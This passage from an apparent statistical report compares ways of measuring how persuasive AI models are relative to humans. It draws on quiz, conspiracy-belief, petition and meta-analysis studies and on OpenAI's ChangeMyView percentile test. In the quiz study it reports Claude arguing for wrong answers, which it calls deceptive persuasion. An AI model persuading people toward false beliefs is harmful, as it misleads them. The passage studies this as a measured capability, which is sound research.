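Colnet and colleagues make a case for plain differences in points. The effect in a population is the average of the effects in its groups, weighted by their size, so if an AI adds 30 points among sceptics and 14 among sympathisers, it should add about 25 in a population that is 70% sceptics. Averaging persuasion rates also requires knowing how many people in each group are already persuaded. But the prediction assumes that the AI has the same effect on sceptics in both populations, which is possible only where enough people remain unpersuaded. Colnet and colleagues also show that each of these measures would stay constant under some pattern of responses, so choosing the best one requires evidence about how people respond as well as mathematics.

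Some evidence of this kind comes from trials of blood pressure drugs that Colnet and colleagues discuss. Treatment prevented about 40% of strokes both in patients with a 1.5% risk and in patients with a 20% risk, so the risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second. The share of strokes prevented was clearly the better summary because it was about the same in both groups.

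The quiz experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues is the closest equivalent for AI persuasion, though its results are less clear-cut. Since 70.2% of answers were right to begin with, Claude had much less room to raise accuracy by arguing for right answers than to lower it by arguing for wrong ones.

| Claude's effect | Arguing for right answers | Arguing for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12.2 | 15.1 |
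| Log-odds | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Persuasion rate | 41% | 22% |
| Persuasion rate among guessers | 41% | 51% |

Claude looks somewhat better at deceptive than truthful persuasion in percentage points, but about twice as good at truthful persuasion by persuasion rate. The last row follows Sheps's advice that the denominator should be the "persons who could have been affected". Suppose that people who don't know an answer guess at random. Then the 29.8% of answers that were wrong would be matched by another 29.8% that were lucky guesses, and the remaining 40.4% would come from people who knew. If Claude can sway only guessers, it can move accuracy by at most 29.8 points in either direction, and deception comes out ahead again. Real quiz takers also have firm misconceptions, so this row is only an illustration, but it shows that the persuasion rate depends on a judgement about who could have changed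 their mind.

### Shares of the possible gain on a rating scale

Education researchers use a similar measure, normalised gain, to compare classes that start at different levels. It divides the improvement in a test score by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

A class whose average score rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, a normalised gain of 50%. In a persuasion experiment, the control group's average should replace the class's starting score. If the control group in the 2026 attitude experiments averaged 50, AI's effect would be 13 of a possible 50 points, a normalised gain of 26%.

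Ratings can rise without anyone changing sides, so this gain is not the share of people AI converted. The gain is also safer to calculate from group averages than from each person's ratings, because someone who drops from 98 to 93 has a gain of −250%, and someone who starts at 100 has no defined gain.

When a persuader tries to lower a rating toward zero, the largest possible change is the starting rating, so the share of the possible change achieved is the percentage reduction. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

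A 20% reduction in belief is 16 points for someone who starts at 80 and 10 points for someone who starts at 50. Everyone could go from 80 to 64 and still believe the theory, so a 20% reduction doesn't mean that a fifth of believers gave it up. Going from 80 to 64 also raises disbelief from 20 to 36, an increase of 80%. Under Sheps's rule, the 20% is the better figure, because the persuader was trying to reduce belief and could reduce it by at most the amount people started with.

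The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison between experiments. On a 0–100 scale, a fall from 80 to 64 is larger in points than a rise from 50 to 63 (16 versus 13), but it is a smaller share of the maximum possible change in that direction (20% versus 26%).

### How many human conversations equal one with an AI?

The persuasion rate suggests another way to compare persuaders, by counting how many human conversations would achieve the same result as one with an AI. Suppose each human conversation converts 25% of the people who are still unpersuaded. Starting from 60%, support would reach 70% after one conversation, 77.5% after two and 83.1% after three. The AI reaches 80% in one, so it is worth between two and three human conversations. The exact number is

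log(share the AI leaves) / log(share one human conversation leaves) = log 0.5 / log 0.75 = 2.4

where both shares are of the original non-supporters. In the quiz, the same calculation makes one conversation with Claude worth 1.7 human ones for right answers and 2.1 for wrong ones.

Unlike an effect ratio, this number has no cap. If the AI converted 90% of the non-supporters in the example, the effect ratio would be 3.6 out of a maximum of 4, but the AI would be worth 8 human conversations. The number also has a practical meaning for a campaign that can send canvassers back to the same street.

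Expressing the AI's effect as a number of human conversations assumes that each conversation persuades the same share of the remaining non-supporters. This is probably wrong, because people who remain unconvinced after one conversation are likely to be harder to persuade than average. In the extreme case, a human can persuade a quarter of non-supporters and never the rest. The first conversation would then convert 25% and later ones nobody, so no number of human conversations would match an AI that converted more than 25%. The first conversation would also convert 25% if all non-supporters had the same 25% chance of being persuaded, so its results can't show which case is true.

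A second canvasser might also repeat the first one's arguments, or annoy people who thought they had settled the matter. If the visits are weeks apart, some of the first visit's effect will have faded by the second. The estimate could also err in the other direction, because a new canvasser may bring a new argument and some people need time to change their minds. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning some persuadees to two or three conversations with humans on the same issue.

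## Standardised differences and percentiles among human persuaders

An experiment with a five-point scale and one with a 0 to 100 slider have no unit in common. To combine them, researchers usually divide each difference by the spread of the answers, which gives a standardised difference, or Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average after AI − average after human) / standard deviation of the outcome

The standard deviation here is the typical spread within each group. If people finish at 61 after talking with an AI and at 56 after talking with a human, and the standard deviation is 25, then *d* is 0.2. Hedges' *g* is the same number with a correction for small samples:

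*g* = *d* × (1 − 3 / (4*N* − 9))

With *N* = 20 participants in total, *g* is 4% smaller than *d*. With 300 it is 0.25% smaller, so the two are practically interchangeable in persuasion research.

The choice of standard deviation matters more. Some researchers use the standard deviation of the final ratings, and others use the standard deviation of the changes from before to after. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 both before and after, and the two sets correlate at 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of 25 × √(2 × 0.2) = 15.8. The same 5-point lead is then a standardised difference of 0.2 by the first method and 0.32 by the second.

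### When the spread shrinks

Suppose an AI is 4 points more persuasive than a human on each of two policies. Ratings of a contested policy average 50 with a standard deviation of 25, so *d* is 4/25, or 0.16. Ratings of a popular policy average 90 and are clustered near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of 10, so *d* is 4/10, or 0.40. Someone who saw only the values of *d* would conclude that the AI's advantage was two and a half times as large on the popular policy, although it was 4 points on both.

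Some crowding is unavoidable when the average is near either end of the scale. On a 0 to 100 scale with an average of *m*, the standard deviation can't exceed √(*m* × (100 − *m*)), which is 50 at an average of 50, 30 at 90 and about 22 at 95.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard deviation is √(*p* × (1 − *p*)). Since the slope of the S-shaped curve is *p* × (1 − *p*), dividing the effect of a small push by the standard deviation leaves √(*p* × (1 − *p*)). The push then looks 2.3 times as strong at 50% as at 95%, compared with about five times as strong when measured in percentage points. Standardising therefore undoes only part of the compression near the ceiling, and how much it undoes is a by-product of the formula rather than a deliberate choice.

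A second way to convert a yes-or-no outcome to a standardised difference is to multiply the logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55. In the middle of the scale, this gives nearly the same result as dividing the difference by the spread: a rise from 50% to 55% is 0.11 standard deviations by the odds ratio and 0.10 by the spread. The results differ more near the top, where a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.41 standard deviations by the odds ratio and 0.19 by the spread.

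### An average near zero

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) made the main attempt to pool standardised differences between AI and human persuaders, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They searched five databases up to 22 May 2025 and kept 7 of 112 papers, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. None of the papers reported a standardised difference, so Hölbling and colleagues calculated each one from averages, standard deviations and test statistics.

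On average, AI and humans were close to equally persuasive, with a pooled *g* of 0.02 in AI's favour (interval −0.048 to 0.093). On a rating scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is a difference of half a point (interval about −1 to 2).

But an average of zero can hide large differences in both directions. Hölbling and colleagues report an *I*² of 76%, which means that sampling error explains only about a quarter of the variation among the 12 estimates. A rough calculation from the published interval and *I*² puts the standard deviation of the true differences at about 0.1. The true difference in individual settings could therefore easily range from −0.2 to 0.2, or from a human lead of 5 points to an AI lead of 5 points.

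The model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the subject together explained 82% of the variation between studies, though none was significant on its own. In the combined analysis, AI's performance relative to humans was 0.49 standard deviations lower in single messages than in conversations, and 0.22 lower in politics than in health.

These figures deserve little weight. The combined analysis estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and the researchers warn of overfitting. GPT-4 was the only model with results in both formats, but its conversations were all about politics and its single messages were all about health. Separating the effect of format from that of subject therefore depends on GPT-3's results with other messages in other studies. The results are also odd. GPT-3 appears more persuasive than GPT-4, and the coefficients for Claude in a quiz add up to −0.07,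 a small human advantage, although Claude was more persuasive than the humans in the quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues.

In the 2026 attitude experiments, the AI's lead ranged from 4.1 points over coached debaters to 8.2 over random laypeople. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 26 points, these leads are roughly 0.16 to 0.32 standard deviations. That is well above the meta-analysis's pooled interval, but the two results don't conflict. Five of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the estimates came from single written messages, which give an AI little chance to present much information. When Hackenburg's team limited a 2026 AI to human message length and speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared too.

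The human persuasion that AI was compared with also differed. Nearly half the participants in the meta-analysis came from the experiments in which Chen and colleagues compared Claude with a professionally made video and campaign advertisements. Outperforming a polished advertisement is little evidence that an AI would outperform a debater typing to a stranger, or the reverse.

Two of the 12 estimates used "perceived message effectiveness", which is how persuasive readers think a message is, rather than measuring persuasion directly. Standardising puts these ratings in the same unit as changes of opinion, so the two look comparable when they may not be.

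### Opinions and signatures

Even two direct measures can rank persuaders differently. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models asked people to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

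Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, they raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points, so the effect on signing in that experiment was at least 0.39 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on support.

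The first experiment crossed five models with three types of conversation. Across these 15 conditions, the effects on support for the petition and on signing it had a correlation of 0.05. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18.

Correlations from so few conditions are very imprecise. The intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.55 for the 15 conditions and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the eight strategies, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. Noise in the individual effects would also make a real correlation look weaker.

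The results are more convincing for the instruction to provide information about the issue. It was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the techniques. Effects on opinions were concentrated among people who hadn't supported the petition, and effects on signing among those who already had. Information may persuade people who are unconvinced, while supporters may mainly need prompting to act. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for ceiling effects and report that these did not explain the difference.

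The petition experiments used only AI persuaders, so they don't show whether AI's lead over humans in changing opinions extends to actions. It did in the later donation experiment, but the researchers had switched to an instruction designed for donations. An AI that leads a canvasser by 6 points on an attitude scale might have a larger lead, a smaller lead or no lead in signatures, and there is no formula for converting one lead into the other.

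### OpenAI's percentile test

A ranking needs no units. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report for OpenAI's o1 model, describes how the company used a ranking to decide how dangerous its models' persuasive abilities were. OpenAI collected posts from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, along with persuasive replies written by humans, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then gave 3,000 grades, rating the persuasiveness of replies from 1 to 5. They didn't know the original poster and didn't have to hold the poster's view.

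OpenAI defined a model's percentile as the probability that a random reply by the model gets a higher grade than a random human reply. This is a win rate, so 50% means that the model and humans perform equally well. GPT-4o, o1 and the smaller o1 models all scored around 80 to 90%. OpenAI described anything above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance" and rated the models' persuasion risk as medium.

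A win rate is not quite what most people mean by a percentile. If AI and human grades both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the AI leads by *d* standard deviations, then

win rate = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. The share of human replies that the AI's average reply beats is Φ(*d*), which is higher:

| AI's lead in standard deviations | Win rate | Share of human replies below the AI's average reply |
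|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 69% |
| 1.19 | 80% | 88% |
| 1.81 | 90% | 96% |
| 2.33 | 95% | 99% |

A model with a win rate of 90% would be at the 96th percentile by the more familiar definition, which is above OpenAI's threshold. Whether a model counts as superhuman could therefore depend on the definition used.

The five-point scale also limits how often a model can beat human replies, because a reply graded 5 can be tied but not beaten. If a tenth of the human replies got a 5, even a model that always got a 5 would have the higher grade in only 90% of pairs. Counting each tie as half a win would raise that to 95%, which is still not above the threshold. OpenAI doesn't explain how it treated ties or how many human replies got a 5, but high grades were likely because it had picked persuasive replies for comparison.

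More fundamentally, the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply was, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and people can admire an argument without changing their views. A win rate of 80 to 90% corresponds to a lead of 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations, several times larger than AI's lead over any group of humans in the 2026 attitude experiments. Models from 2024 are unlikely to have been that much more persuasive, so the grades probably also reflect something else, such as clear writing. OpenAI also concluded that o1's arguments were "similarly persuasive" to human ones, which is hard to reconcile with winning four out of five comparisons.

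Linch contrasts GPT-4o's score of about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test with the 98th percentile that the Zurich researchers claimed among real users of the same forum. Part of the gap may come from how each percentile is defined. Ranking a persuader among users usually gives a more extreme number than counting how often one reply beats another, because persuaders' averages vary less than single replies do.

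OpenAI repeated the test in early 2025 and reported the same result in the *o3-mini System Card* and the *Deep research System Card*. By the second report, the company was reconsidering its approach and noted that real influence campaigns depend on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure as well as on good text.

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it formally tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits those to severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. The company said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are, investigate influence operations and prohibit using its products to manipulate political views.

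Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The critical review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society needs to respond to parts of the problem, but objects that OpenAI also left persuasion off its list of risks to research further. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

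Losing the old test matters little because it was a poor measure of persuasion. It matters more that there is no longer a regular, published score, since experiments that measured actual changes of opinion could have supplied a better score.

### No human above the AI

Ranking persuaders by how far they move people is closer to what OpenAI's percentile seemed to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in their first two 2026 experiments. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part both before and after coaching. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in this analysis.

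These individual estimates are very imprecise because each rests on few conversations, about eight for each random layperson and 25 for each coached debater. Suppose chance typically moves a persuadee's final rating by 15 points, after adjustment for the first rating. A layperson's raw average over eight conversations would then have a standard error of about 5 points. Even if all 132 random laypeople were equally persuasive, with a true effect of 4.7 points, chance would put about five of their averages above the AI's, and the highest would be around 18 points.

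Statisticians deal with this by shrinking each raw average towards the group's average:

shrunk estimate = group average + *k* × (raw average − group average)

*k* = *t*² / (*t*² + *e*²)

Here *t* is the standard deviation of persuaders' true averages, and *e* is the standard error of one persuader's raw average. If *t* is 0.7 points and *e* is 3, then *k* is only 0.05. A coached debater with a raw average of 20 points, far above the AI's, would get an estimate of about 10.2.

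The published 9.9 is barely above the coached debaters' group average of 9.7, so the shrinkage must have been strong. "None of 318 exceeded the AI" therefore adds little to the finding that the AI beat each group's average, and is weak evidence that no individual was better.

The spread of 0.7 points is uncertain. For the elite debaters, the statistical model estimated a spread of exactly zero, and the researchers substituted 0.7, a figure pooled across all the groups. The debaters may still have differed in skill. With about 18 conversations each, luck alone would spread their raw averages by 3.5 points. A true spread of 2 points would raise that only to 4.0, an increase that is hard to detect with 56 people.

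Another part of the same project suggests that people do differ in how persuasive they are. The laypeople selected from the tournament had an effect of 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for random laypeople. If selecting roughly the best tenth explained the whole gain, the true spread among laypeople would be at least 1.4 points, and more if the tournament sometimes picked the wrong people. Better pay and practice probably explain some of the gain, so this estimate is rough.

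Hackenburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis without shrinkage. They found that three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5% level, compared with about 16 that they would expect by chance. That number assumes every human is exactly as persuasive as the AI, which the group averages already rule out. If everyone instead performed at their group's average, the expected number would be below one, assuming chance variation of 15 to 20 points per conversation. The small excess could be a fluke, or a few of the 275 persuaders could be exceptional.

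Still, the AI very probably outranks nearly all of the coached debaters. The exact share depends on their spread. With a lead of 4.1 points and a true spread of 0.7, practically none of them would be above the AI. With a spread of 2 points, about 2% would be, and with a spread of 4, about 15%. The lead is the same in all three cases, so a high rank may mean only that humans are very similar to each other.

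The same lead gives a very different number when expressed as a win rate between conversations. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 26, someone who talked with the AI would finish with a higher rating than someone who talked with a coached debater in about 54% of random pairs. That is far below OpenAI's 95% threshold, though the AI is probably above that threshold in a ranking of persuaders.

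More conversations per person would show whether any human can match the AI. If the ten best persuaders each held 200 new conversations, the standard error of each person's average would fall to about 1 point. The conversations would have to be new, because chance is part of why those ten scored highest in the old ones.
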